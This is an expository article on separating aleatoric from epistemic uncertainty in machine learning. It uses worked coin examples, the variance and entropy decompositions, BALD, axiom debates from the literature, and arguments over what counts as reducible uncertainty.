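# Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in learned decision-making systems when data are limited

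## Chance, ignorance and the basic terms

A system that makes predictions can be unsure of an outcome because the outcome is random, or because the system has seen too little data to know the odds. Suppose one coin has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses, and another once in 2. A sensible forecaster gives each a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but the forecast for the second coin is based on far less evidence, so one more toss changes it more. If both coins now land heads, the forecast rises to 50.5% for the first coin and 60% for the second.

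The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses nearly the same pair of coins to distinguish the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much there is). The evidence is perfectly balanced for both coins, but it has much weight only for the coin tossed a hundred times.

Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise for short, is the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still can't predict the next toss with better than 50% accuracy. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance for short, is uncertainty about what the true probabilities are. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) gives the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, which involves no chance. Someone who knows no Swahili may also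 give each answer a 50% probability, but can remove that uncertainty by looking the word up in a dictionary.

Total uncertainty is the uncertainty of the overall prediction, including both noise and ignorance. It is equal for the two coins, since both forecasts are 50%, but far more of it comes from ignorance for the barely tested coin. If that coin is bent and lands heads nine times in ten, someone who knew this could predict its next toss much more reliably than a fair coin's, so a good part of what looks like chance in the 50% forecast is ignorance.

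### Beliefs about a coin

A coin's bias, θ, is the probability that it lands heads. Someone who doesn't know θ can still find some values more plausible than others and express this as a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Each value of θ determines a distribution over heads and tails, so the belief is a distribution over distributions, usually called a second-order distribution.

The belief held before any tosses is the prior. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every bias as equally plausible. The belief after the tosses is the posterior, and Bayes' rule produces it by multiplying the prior by the probability of the data under each bias:

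p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × p(data | θ)

For h heads and t tails, the last factor is θ^h (1 − θ)^t. With a uniform prior, the posterior has this same shape, rescaled so that it integrates to 1, and its mean is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). The mean is one half for both coins, 51/102 for the one tossed a hundred times and 2/4 for the one tossed twice, but the spreads differ. When heads and tails are equal in number, the standard deviation of the posterior after n tosses is 0.5/√(n + 3), which is 0.049 after a hundred tosses and 0.224 after two. The central 95% of the posterior probability lies between biases of 0.40 and 0.60 for the first coin and between 0.09 and 0.91 for the second. There is still about a one in ten chance that the second coin's bias exceeds 0.8.

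The forecaster predicts the next toss by averaging θ over the posterior. This gives the predictive distribution, in which the probability of heads is the posterior mean and the probability of tails is one minus that mean. After one more head, the posterior means become 52/103 and 3/5, the 50.5% and 60% given earlier.

Averaging also removes the difference between the coins. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the extreme case, in which a uniform belief over all biases and complete certainty that the coin is fair both average to exactly 1/2. They quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge". If a system outputs only its predictive distribution, the user cannot tell which of these states it is in. To preserve the distinction, the system has to keep the second-order distribution, or a substitute for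 it, until someone uses it.

The drawback is that the prior matters most when data are few, and a measure of ignorance after two tosses depends mostly on it. Suppose the forecaster initially believes that most coins are close to fair, as firmly as if she had already seen 9 heads and 9 tails. The spread for the barely tested coin falls from 0.224 to 0.104, though it has still been tossed only twice. The spread for the well-tested coin barely changes, from 0.049 to 0.045.

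A uniform prior does not avoid the problem, because it is not neutral about every quantity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a uniform belief about the edge length of a cube is not a uniform belief about its volume. Some philosophers and statisticians prefer to represent belief by a set of probabilities. This distinguishes a coin known to be fair, which gets the single value 0.5, from a coin nobody has tossed, which gets the full range from 0 to 1. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the width of the range is a poor measure of how much evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range is wide even though there is evidence.

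### Forecasts, ensembles and policies

Forecasts are calibrated if outcomes given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. For example, if a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 30 of them. Calibration doesn't show whether the uncertainty in a forecast comes from chance or from ignorance. Suppose a jar holds bent coins, half biased toward heads and half biased equally strongly toward tails. If a forecaster draws a thousand of them and gives a 50% chance of heads for the first toss of each, about 500 will land heads. The forecasts are calibrated even though the forecaster doesn't know which way any particular coin is biased.

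For a large neural network, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. A common substitute is an ensemble, in which a developer trains several models separately on the same task and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five models each estimate the probability that a scan shows a tumour. If the estimates are 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, they average 0.5 and all put the probability close to one half. If they are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the estimates differ widely. This matches the example of the coins only to the extent that the disagreement reflects the lack of data.

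Describing systems that act requires three more terms. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, like a blackjack player's rule to draw another card below 17 and stop otherwise. The return is the total reward of one run, such as the £40 the player wins one evening. The value is the average return under a given policy, and for this player it might be a loss of £5 an evening. Returns vary around the value because the cards are random, and this variation is noise. The player's uncertainty about the value itself is ignorance, and it is still large after one good evening.

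### Where the words come from

The word "probability" has covered both ideas from the beginning. In *The Emergence of Probability*, Ian Hacking dated the modern concept to about 1660 and called it "essentially dual" because it concerned both degrees of belief and devices that produce stable long-run frequencies. Early applications included both. In 1662 John Graunt drew statistical inferences from counts in London's records of deaths. A few years later the young Leibniz proposed a scale from 0 to 1 for degrees of proof in law, or how well a claim is supported.

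The idea that describing a belief takes more than one number is older than machine learning. In *The Probability of Induction* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Peirce imagined someone who takes a bean from a large bag, hides it under a thimble, and tries to judge its colour by drawing other beans, putting each one back. One white and one black bean suggest an even chance, as do a thousand draws split about equally, but only the thousand draws justify real confidence in that figure. Peirce concluded that "not one number but two are requisite", the probability and the amount of knowledge behind it. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way it gives the conclusion a firmer basis.

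The terms, as now used, came to machine learning through engineering, where "aleatory" is the usual form. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the discussion to two special issues of the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, from 1996 and 2004. A risk analysis for a bridge shows why engineers need the distinction. The strength of next winter's worst storm is a matter of chance, and an analyst can draw a curve giving the probability that the load on the bridge exceeds each level. Other quantities in the calculation are fixed but poorly known. Each plausible set of values for them gives a different curve, so the analyst ends up with a family of curves.

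Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. The label therefore depends partly on the modeller, and researchers still argue over what "reducible" should mean. Engineers still use the distinction. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treat the two kinds as often occurring together and interacting.

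In machine learning, Senge and colleagues argued for the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in 2014 and applied it to medical decisions. It became popular a few years later, mainly through work by Yarin Gal, including a 2017 paper with Alex Kendall on neural networks that interpret images. Hüllermeier and Waegeman published a survey of methods in 2021. By 2024, a new preprint with both terms in its title or abstract appeared nearly every day, according to the ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*.

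The terms came into wide use without agreement on what they mean. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the popular account from Gal and his co-authors attaches several different mathematical quantities to each term. "Aleatoric" can mean the scatter in the training data, for example, or the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data. These quantities can differ greatly. If someone tosses a fair coin forever to learn its bias, the total randomness in the record of tosses keeps growing, while the uncertainty about the bias shrinks to nothing. If the task were instead to predict the next toss, the uncertainty would stay the same. Asking how much noise there is is therefore useful only after specifying what the system is meant to predict.

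### Three ways of having too little data

The simplest kind of data shortage is having few examples overall, as with the coin tossed twice. Collecting more of the same data reduces the shortage, but uncertainty falls slowly. By the formula above, halving the spread for the coin tossed a hundred times would take about 300 more tosses.

A system can also have many examples overall but few that resemble the case at hand. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite the first death of a driver in a self-driving car, which happened after 130 million miles of testing. Varshney and Alemzadeh, who analysed the accident in 2016, attributed the failure to extremely rare circumstances.

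How near an example must be to a new point to be informative about it depends on what the learner assumes. In one of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's illustrations, the learner must decide whether new points on a plane lie inside an unknown rectangle, given points already marked as inside or outside. If the rectangle's sides must run parallel to the axes, every rectangle that fits the marked points gives the same answer for two of the three new points. If the rectangle can tilt, the same data leave all three answers uncertain. Strong assumptions therefore make distant examples informative. Flexible learners such as neural networks make weak assumptions, so they tend to be left with a lot of ignorance where examples are sparse. A strong assumption can be false, however, and the certainty that depends on it is then unjustified.

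The third shortage, and the hardest to notice, occurs when the data contain no examples of a kind the system needs. Somebody may swap the coin for another between tosses, or a new rule may allow an "invalid" outcome that no earlier toss could have had. The same problem arises in real classification tasks when new classes appear. Researchers call a case out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data the system was trained on. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) also include missing records and changes in how data are collected among such problems, and complain that research on uncertainty has largely ignored them.

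More tosses of the old coin do not help here, and the posterior does not show that the coin has changed. After the swap, the forecaster who saw a hundred tosses still has a narrow belief centred on one half, with a standard deviation of 0.049, about a coin she has never seen tossed. Her calculation assumed that every toss came from the same coin, and she could not have predicted from the hundred results when that would stop being true.

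## How total uncertainty is divided into two numbers

A forecaster who keeps her whole posterior for a coin can see both kinds of uncertainty in it. Most systems need a shorter summary, because they have to rank thousands of cases or compare each one with a threshold. The usual approach is to measure total uncertainty as one number and split it into the sum of a noise part and an ignorance part. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derives two such splits for neural networks, one based on variance and the other on entropy. Both assume the posterior is already available, and obtaining one for a neural network is a separate problem.

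### The variance version

Count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let Y be the result of the next toss. If the coin has bias θ, the variance of Y is θ(1 − θ). This is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.09 for one that lands heads nine times in ten, and 0 for one with heads on both sides. The forecaster doesn't know θ, so she predicts with its posterior mean, m, and her total uncertainty is the average squared gap between Y and m. The gap has two parts:

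Y − m = (Y − θ) + (θ − m)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squares of the two parts plus a cross term, 2(Y − θ)(θ − m). Whatever value θ has, Y averages out to θ, so the cross term averages out to zero. What remains is

Var(Y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

where E is an average over the posterior. The noise is E[θ(1 − θ)], the variance the forecaster would still face if someone told her θ, averaged over the values she finds plausible. The ignorance is Var(θ), the square of the posterior's standard deviation. Statisticians call the equation the law of total variance. It holds for any numerical outcome, such as tomorrow's temperature: the total is the average variance under each plausible model plus the variance of the models' means.

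With a uniform prior, the posterior for the coin that landed heads once in two tosses has a standard deviation of 0.224. Squaring that gives the ignorance, 0.05. The forecast is 50%, so the total is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the remaining 0.20 is noise. For the coin that landed heads 50 times in 100, the ignorance is 0.0024 and the noise is about 0.2476. When a coin has landed heads and tails equally often, ignorance makes up 1/(n + 3) of the total after n tosses, which is a third before the first toss, a fifth after two, and just under 1% after a hundred.

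The same arithmetic works for an ensemble if we treat its members as samples from the posterior. In the tumour example, the estimates that run from 0.1 to 0.9 have a variance of 0.08, which is the epistemic uncertainty, and an average θ(1 − θ) of 0.17, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. These values are close to those for a coin that has never been tossed. When the estimates run from 0.48 to 0.52, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.0002 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.2498.

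The noise figure is itself an estimate, and it is unreliable when data are limited. The forecaster's 0.20 is an average over every bias she still finds plausible. The true noise is 0.25 if the barely tested coin is fair and 0.09 if it lands heads nine times in ten. Her estimate also changes as she learns, although the coin has not changed. If heads and tails come up equally often, it rises from 0.17 before any toss to 0.2476 after a hundred.

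### The entropy version

Variance doesn't suit outcomes that aren't numbers. A picture may show a cat, a horse or a truck, and these have no mean. Entropy needs only their probabilities. If a forecaster gives an outcome probability p and it happens, her surprise is −ln p: zero for an outcome she was sure of, 0.693 for one she gave 50%, and 2.303 for one she gave 10%. Entropy is the average surprise she expects:

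H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

The unit of entropy is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base 2. One bit equals 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325.

To get the split, compare the forecaster with someone who knows θ. The forecaster predicts with the averaged distribution p̄, and the other person with the true one, p_θ. The forecaster will be more surprised on average, and the excess is Σ p_θ(y) ln[p_θ(y)/p̄(y)]. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative. Averaging over the posterior gives

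H(p̄) = E[H(p_θ)] + E[KL(p_θ ‖ p̄)]

The expected entropy, E[H(p_θ)], measures the aleatoric uncertainty, and the average excess surprise measures the epistemic uncertainty. The excess equals the mutual information between the next toss and the coin's bias, which is the amount by which learning the bias is expected to reduce the entropy of the toss.

If a coin has landed heads and tails equally often in n tosses and the prior is uniform, the noise is the sum of 1/k for every whole number k from n/2 + 2 to n + 2. Before any toss the noise is 1/2. After two tosses it is 1/3 + 1/4, and after a hundred it is 1/52 + 1/53 + ... + 1/102. The ignorance is the total uncertainty, 0.693, minus the noise.

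| Record of the coin | Noise (variance) | Ignorance (variance) | Noise (nats) | Ignorance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 1 head in 2 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 | 0.583 | 0.110 |
| 50 heads in 100 | 0.2476 | 0.0024 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) prove in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that both versions are the same law of total variance, with distance measured by squared differences in one and by KL divergence in the other. For a coin, they show that the mutual information in nats is at least twice the variance of θ. These two quantities are nearly equal when the belief is narrow and centred on one half. After a hundred tosses, for example, the mutual information is 0.00488 and twice the variance is 0.00485.

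Mutual information and variance diverge when m, the centre of the belief about θ, is near 0 or 1. For a narrow belief, the mutual information is about Var(θ)/[2m(1 − m)]. This is twice the variance at m = 0.5 and more than ten times the variance at m = 0.95, because a small error about a rare event can cause a large surprise. The two measures can therefore rank the same pair of cases in opposite orders.

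Each version is also awkward for continuous outcomes. Variance is in squared units, such as squared degrees. Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots, but then the parts no longer add up to the total. The entropy of a continuous outcome can be negative, which is hard to interpret as an amount of uncertainty.

Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the bias would reveal as much about the next toss as seeing the next toss would reveal about the bias. This makes it a natural score for deciding which data to collect. Houlsby and colleagues proposed this use in 2011 and called it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The system scores many inputs whose outcomes it hasn't seen and requests the outcome of the one with the highest mutual information. An input whose outcome is pure noise scores zero, however unpredictable the outcome is.

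Depeweg and colleagues compared asking for the input with the highest mutual information with asking for the one with the highest total entropy, over 150 rounds on three small problems. They measured the log-probability that the resulting model gave to new data, where higher is better. When the amount of noise varied from input to input, mutual information scored −1.79 and total entropy −1.92. In a simulated control problem with more complicated noise, the scores were 1.18 and 0.57. The scores on the third problem were almost the same (−2.04 and −2.06), because epistemic and total uncertainty were high in the same places.

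### A coin that always lands the same way

Suppose the forecaster learns that an untossed coin has either two heads or two tails, and she considers these equally likely. Her forecast for the first toss is 50% heads, so the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Either coin would always land the same way, so the noise is zero and the ignorance is the full 0.693 nats, or 1 bit, which is the maximum for any belief about a coin. A forecaster who has no idea what the bias is, and has a uniform prior over it, has only 0.193 nats of ignorance, or 0.28 bits.

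Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, think this is the wrong way round. Someone who has ruled out every bias except 0 and 1 knows a good deal about the coin, while the uniform belief is the standard way to represent knowing nothing. They conclude that mutual information is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance". They propose six axioms for any measure of the three quantities:

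- Noise, ignorance and total uncertainty are never negative.
- Ignorance is zero when the belief is certain of a single value of θ.
- Ignorance and total uncertainty are greatest for the uniform belief.
- Spreading a belief out without moving its mean does not lower ignorance or total uncertainty. (A strict version says it raises both.)
- Moving a belief toward the centre, where all outcomes are equally likely, does not lower noise or total uncertainty. (Again, a strict version says it raises both.)
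- Moving a belief without changing its shape leaves ignorance the same.

Mutual information violates the axiom about the uniform belief, as the two-headed or two-tailed coin shows. It also violates the one about moving a belief. Wimmer and colleagues compare a belief spread evenly over biases from 0.3 to 0.7 with one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. The mutual information rises from 0.027 to 0.030 nats, although both beliefs are equally wide. (The paper gives a larger gap, 0.04 against 0.08 bits, but working out the integrals gives 0.039 and 0.043.)

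One argument for mutual information is that the two remaining hypotheses disagree as much as two models of a coin can, because they make opposite predictions with certainty. A single toss would also show which one is correct, so data are more informative here than for any other belief. Finally, if noise and ignorance have to add up to the total, all of the uncertainty must be ignorance, because everybody agrees that neither of the possible coins is random.

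The ICLR Blogposts article on the dichotomy describes this as a clash between two well-grounded definitions, one based on how much the plausible models disagree and the other on how many there are. It takes the axioms to imply that ignorance is close to zero for the two-headed or two-tailed coin, but none of the six states this. The spreading axiom instead implies that a forecaster who has narrowed the coin to these two possibilities is at least as ignorant as one who holds the uniform belief. For each bias θ, moving a fraction θ of the uniform belief's weight to "always heads" and the rest to "always tails" produces an even split between the two extremes without changing the mean, so her belief is a spread-out version of the uniform one. The axiom about the uniform belief doesn't allow her ignorance to be greater, so the two must tie. The strict version of the spreading axiom requires it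 to be greater, so no measure can satisfy both that version and the axiom about the uniform belief.

Much of the dispute comes from asking how ignorant the forecaster is without specifying what she is ignorant about. She needs 1 bit of information to find out which of the two coins she has, but about 6.6 bits to find out an unknown bias to the nearest hundredth, which she gains slowly from tosses. The uniform belief therefore leaves her more to learn about the coin, but with the belief split between the extremes, her ignorance makes her forecast of the next toss worse. Mutual information with the next toss measures this effect on the forecast, not how much she has left to learn about the coin.

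*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) responded to the criticism by returning to variance. It treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question, applies the variance split to each, and adds up the results. This extends variance to outcomes that aren't numbers and shows which labels the ignorance concerns. For one patient's scan, an ensemble's ignorance was close to zero for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma, so a doctor could annotate more examples of just those two.

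The new measure satisfies the axiom about moving a belief, since variance doesn't depend on where a distribution is centered. It still assigns the most ignorance to the two-headed or two-tailed coin, at 0.25 per label compared with 0.083 for the uniform belief. Sale and colleagues accept this and call the axiom about the uniform belief controversial. They also add an axiom that a mixture of certain outcomes contains no noise. If a measure's noise and ignorance add up to its total uncertainty, all the uncertainty in such a mixture must then be ignorance.

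Sale and colleagues also corrected the earlier paper, which four of them had co-written. Wimmer and colleagues had claimed there that mutual information violates the spreading axiom, but the two beliefs in their example have different means, so the axiom doesn't apply. Sale and colleagues proved that the label-wise entropy measure of ignorance always rises when a belief spreads out around the same mean. For a coin, that measure is twice the mutual information.

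The choice of measure made little difference in tests on ensembles of five networks trained on pictures of clothing. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher for pictures of handwritten digits, which the networks were not trained on. A randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen piece of clothing 88.2% of the time with the variance measure and 89.5% with mutual information.

Later papers have revised the axioms. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), which Sale and Hüllermeier also co-wrote, keeps the requirement about the uniform belief for total uncertainty but drops it for ignorance. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) revises the list again and offers measures that satisfy it for numerical outcomes. Variance fails this list too, though for a different reason.

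Wimmer and colleagues also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of ignorance and noise. They argue that before any data arrive, total uncertainty and ignorance should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting ignorance from the total then leaves zero for noise, even if the coin is very noisy. They suggest that this difference is at best a lower bound on the noise, and that the bound should rise toward the true level as data accumulate.

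Wimmer and colleagues checked this by training networks on between 1% and 100% of two image collections, using the entropy version of the split. In three of four cases, the noise estimate started high and fell as the data grew. Since the images were the same throughout, some of what the method had counted as noise was ignorance. The ensembles had only ten members, which is typical because training takes a lot of computation. They warn that so few models can miss plausible ones and distort the estimate of ignorance.

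### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues, in the full 2025 version of their paper, argue that nobody has to choose a measure of uncertainty by intuition. The choice follows from what the forecaster has to do. Suppose she takes an action a, the truth turns out to be z, and she suffers a loss ℓ(a, z). Her uncertainty is the loss she expects from the action that looks best to her:

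h(p) = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

The measure of uncertainty depends on how a forecaster's predictions are scored. If she has to name a number and the loss is squared error, she does best to name the mean, and her expected loss is the variance. If she has to state probabilities and the loss is the negative log of the probability she gave the outcome, she does best to state what she believes, and her expected loss is the entropy. Now suppose she only has to call heads or tails and loses £1 if she is wrong. She believes that θ, the coin's probability of heads, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, so she calls heads and expects to lose 30p. Learning the exact value of θ wouldn't change her call, so her ignorance of it adds nothing to her expected loss, even though the variance of θ and the mutual information between θ and the outcome are both above zero.

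Under this definition, the task determines whether a forecaster who believes the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed is more ignorant than one with a uniform belief about its bias. If the task is to predict the first toss under either of the usual losses, ignorance adds the most to the expected loss when belief is split between the two extremes. If the task is to name the bias to within 0.01, the first forecaster fails half the time and the second about 98% of the time.

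Bickford Smith and colleagues divide h by how far it can be expected to fall when new data arrive, rather than into a noise part and an ignorance part. The expected fall depends on the loss, how the system learns, and how the data are collected. When the amount of new data grows without limit, the expected fall is the reducible uncertainty and the rest of h is irreducible. The reducible part can be negative, because an overconfident forecaster becomes less certain as she learns.

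The long-run reduction in entropy differs from mutual information. For the barely tested coin, total uncertainty after one head and one tail is 0.693 nats. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, endless tossing would lower the forecast's entropy to 0.325 nats, so 0.368 nats are reducible. If the coin is fair, none of the total is reducible. The mutual information is 0.110 nats in both cases, because the forecaster has to average over all the biases she finds plausible. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that, for a suitable model and given her beliefs, this average is the best estimate of the long-run reduction under squared error, though it can be far off for any particular coin.

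They therefore call BALD a potentially very inaccurate estimator of long-run reducible uncertainty. To test it, they used models that allow exact Bayesian updating and are guaranteed to converge to the truth eventually, so any error had to come from having too few data to simulate future observations well. The error was large after one observation and shrank as the number of observations grew to a thousand. They note that in some earlier experiments, assuming that all uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate than BALD. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and proves that ignorance can't in general be both the mutual information and the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more data.

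BALD chose more useful data than total entropy even in cases where total entropy was the more accurate estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty, so accuracy at estimating that reduction doesn't seem to explain why BALD works. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that it works because it estimates how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next observation. In their tests it was more accurate at this, though they don't claim that this always holds.

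The figure is exactly right for the barely tested coin, because the next toss narrows the posterior by the same amount whether it lands heads or tails. The forecaster therefore gains 0.110 nats about the bias, whatever the bias is. A system that picks one example at a time and reassesses after each needs only this short-run figure, but the figure is a poor basis for predicting how good the system would become with a much larger dataset.

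### Measuring the distance from the truth

The forecaster computes all these figures from her own beliefs, so they can't reveal that the beliefs are wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist on checking models against outside data. Alamri and colleagues build the check into the split itself. They imagine drawing outcomes from the model's beliefs and scoring the true probabilities on them. The expected loss, which they call the subjective risk, has three parts:

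subjective risk = grounding + disagreement + average entropy

The disagreement measures ignorance and the average entropy measures noise, with the formula for each depending on the loss. Grounding is the distance between the averaged forecast and the truth. For the barely tested coin under squared loss, the disagreement is 0.05 and the average entropy is 0.20, as before. If the coin is fair, the grounding is zero and the subjective risk is 0.25. If it lands heads nine times in ten, the grounding is (0.5 − 0.9)², or 0.16, and the subjective risk is 0.41. The forecaster's disagreement and average entropy are the same for both coins. Only someone who knows the true bias can compute the grounding, so it is mainly useful for theory and for experiments with known probabilities.

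If the true distribution is scored on outcomes drawn from the model, rather than the usual reverse, the surprise loss gives an infinite penalty whenever the model assigns any probability to something that can't happen. The penalty for overlooking something that can happen is milder. Alamri and colleagues connect this to hallucination in language models, where a system confidently produces statements with no basis in fact.

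They think the argument over axioms is really about which loss to use. Wimmer and colleagues wanted epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when a belief moves, and they prove that this happens only if the loss is quadratic, which leads to variance. But for outcomes like a coin toss, no quadratic loss can give an unlimited penalty for believing in something nearly impossible, so a designer has to choose between the two properties.

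The framework also separates the effects of more data, more computing power and a more flexible model. The part that depends on data includes the expected reduction of Bickford Smith and colleagues as a special case. In a simulation with known probabilities, a neural network trained on few examples made overconfident predictions that were far from the true probabilities. With more examples it became both more uncertain and more accurate, so a fall in uncertainty would have been a misleading sign of progress.

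Alamri and colleagues then varied the size of the network. Even with 20,000 training examples, networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. More data of the same kind could not remove this excess, so it would usually count as noise. But it disappeared when they made the network wider.

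## What counts as reducible

Researchers usually tell aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty apart by asking whether more data would reduce the uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017) describe epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Robin Young, in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, calls this the most-cited definition in the field. The definition works for a single coin. As a forecaster keeps tossing it, she becomes less uncertain about its bias, until only noise remains. The definition works less well when she can also examine the coin or change her model, or when she can toss only a different coin.

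### Adding a feature

Suppose a jar holds equal numbers of red and blue coins. The red coins land heads 90% of the time and the blue coins 10%. Someone repeatedly draws a coin, tosses it once and puts it back, and a forecaster predicts each result. If she can't see the colours, the chance of heads is one half, and watching more tosses won't improve on a 50% forecast, so all 0.693 nats of her uncertainty are noise. If she sees the colour of the same coins before each toss, the noise is only 0.325 nats.

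"The true probability of heads" therefore has no single value. It is 0.5 for a coin from the jar and 0.9 for a red coin from the jar. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that further independent draws from the same source can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but measuring another feature can. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) adds that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict how it lands with better than even odds, so even the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty can turn out to be epistemic.

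A new feature can also add ignorance. Suppose the forecaster has seen 20 tosses, 10 of them heads. If she ignores colour and starts from a uniform prior, she has 0.671 nats of noise and 0.022 of ignorance. Suppose also that ten of those tosses were of red coins, with nine heads, and ten were of blue coins, with one head. If she keeps a separate belief for each colour, she has 0.412 nats of noise and 0.038 of ignorance about the next toss of either colour. Her total uncertainty has fallen by a third, but her ignorance has risen because she has only ten tosses from which to learn each bias. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off for points on a graph. Two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature may separate when plotted on two, but the same number of points then leaves more of the space empty.

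### When the model is too simple

Suppose instead that the jar holds four kinds of coin in equal numbers: large red, small red, large blue and small blue. The large red and small blue coins land heads nine times in ten, and the other two kinds once in ten. The forecaster sees both colour and size but uses logistic regression, a model in which each feature shifts the forecast by a fixed amount regardless of the other. Coins of each colour land heads half the time overall, as do coins of each size, so the best such model ignores both features and gives every coin 50%. After a million tosses its forecasts still have an entropy of 0.693 nats, while a model that could combine colour with size would reach 0.325. The difference of 0.368 nats comes from the restriction on the model, not from chance or a shortage of tosses.

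Researchers disagree about whether the 0.368 nats are aleatoric or epistemic. The ICLR Blogposts article on the dichotomy describes one group that defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model of the chosen type would still face with unlimited data, which makes the 0.368 nats aleatoric. They are also aleatoric under any rule that all epistemic uncertainty must vanish as the data grow without limit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, by contrast, count switching to a stronger model as a way of reducing uncertainty, which would make the 0.368 nats epistemic. Their position is stronger if aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities, since someone who knew the four biases would not face the extra uncertainty.

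The model's estimate of its own epistemic uncertainty leaves out its bias. If a developer trains an ensemble of logistic regressions on a million tosses, all their forecasts are very close to 50%. The forecasts hardly disagree, so the standard formulas attribute almost all of the 0.693 nats to noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in the position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that this happens generally: when a method doesn't account for a model's bias, it overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty.

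Others would put such errors in a separate category. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate. Common safeguards do little about it. Averaging over several models, for example, covers only the models someone thought to include. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in the position paper *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, also propose adding a third source, uncertainty about the domain, to the usual two.

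Alamri and colleagues found that logistic regression has the same problem as their networks with only one or two hidden units. Logistic regression could draw only a straight boundary between two classes separated by a curve, so its excess uncertainty levelled off at that of the best straight-line model as the training set grew. Wider networks could fit the curve, but with only 200 examples the widest almost memorised the data, and networks of intermediate width came closest to the true probabilities. On one training set, a network with layers 2 units wide and one with layers 64 units wide were equally far from the true probabilities, but the narrow one was too uncertain and the wide one too confident.

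Alamri and colleagues conclude that the question "is this uncertainty reducible?" is incomplete without a named resource for reducing it, such as data, computing power or a more flexible model. In the coin example, a larger model would remove the 0.368 nats, but more tosses would not.

### The modeller's choice

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had drawn a more radical conclusion in 2009. If the boundary moves whenever an engineer measures something new or refines a model, then engineers use "epistemic" to tell colleagues which uncertainties they will try to reduce and "aleatory" for those they will leave alone. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* likewise calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) applies the idea to physics, where a richer model may track hidden variables that a simpler one treats as noise.

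The ICLR Blogposts article argues that there are two reasonable ways to describe the uncertainty of a chatbot that can ask its user follow-up questions. In the first, the chatbot's uncertainty about the right answer is epistemic while it can still ask, because asking could reduce it. The same uncertainty becomes aleatoric when the chatbot stops asking, and epistemic again if it comes up with another question. In the second, every new message changes the input, so each step has a different uncertainty and none of them ever changes type.

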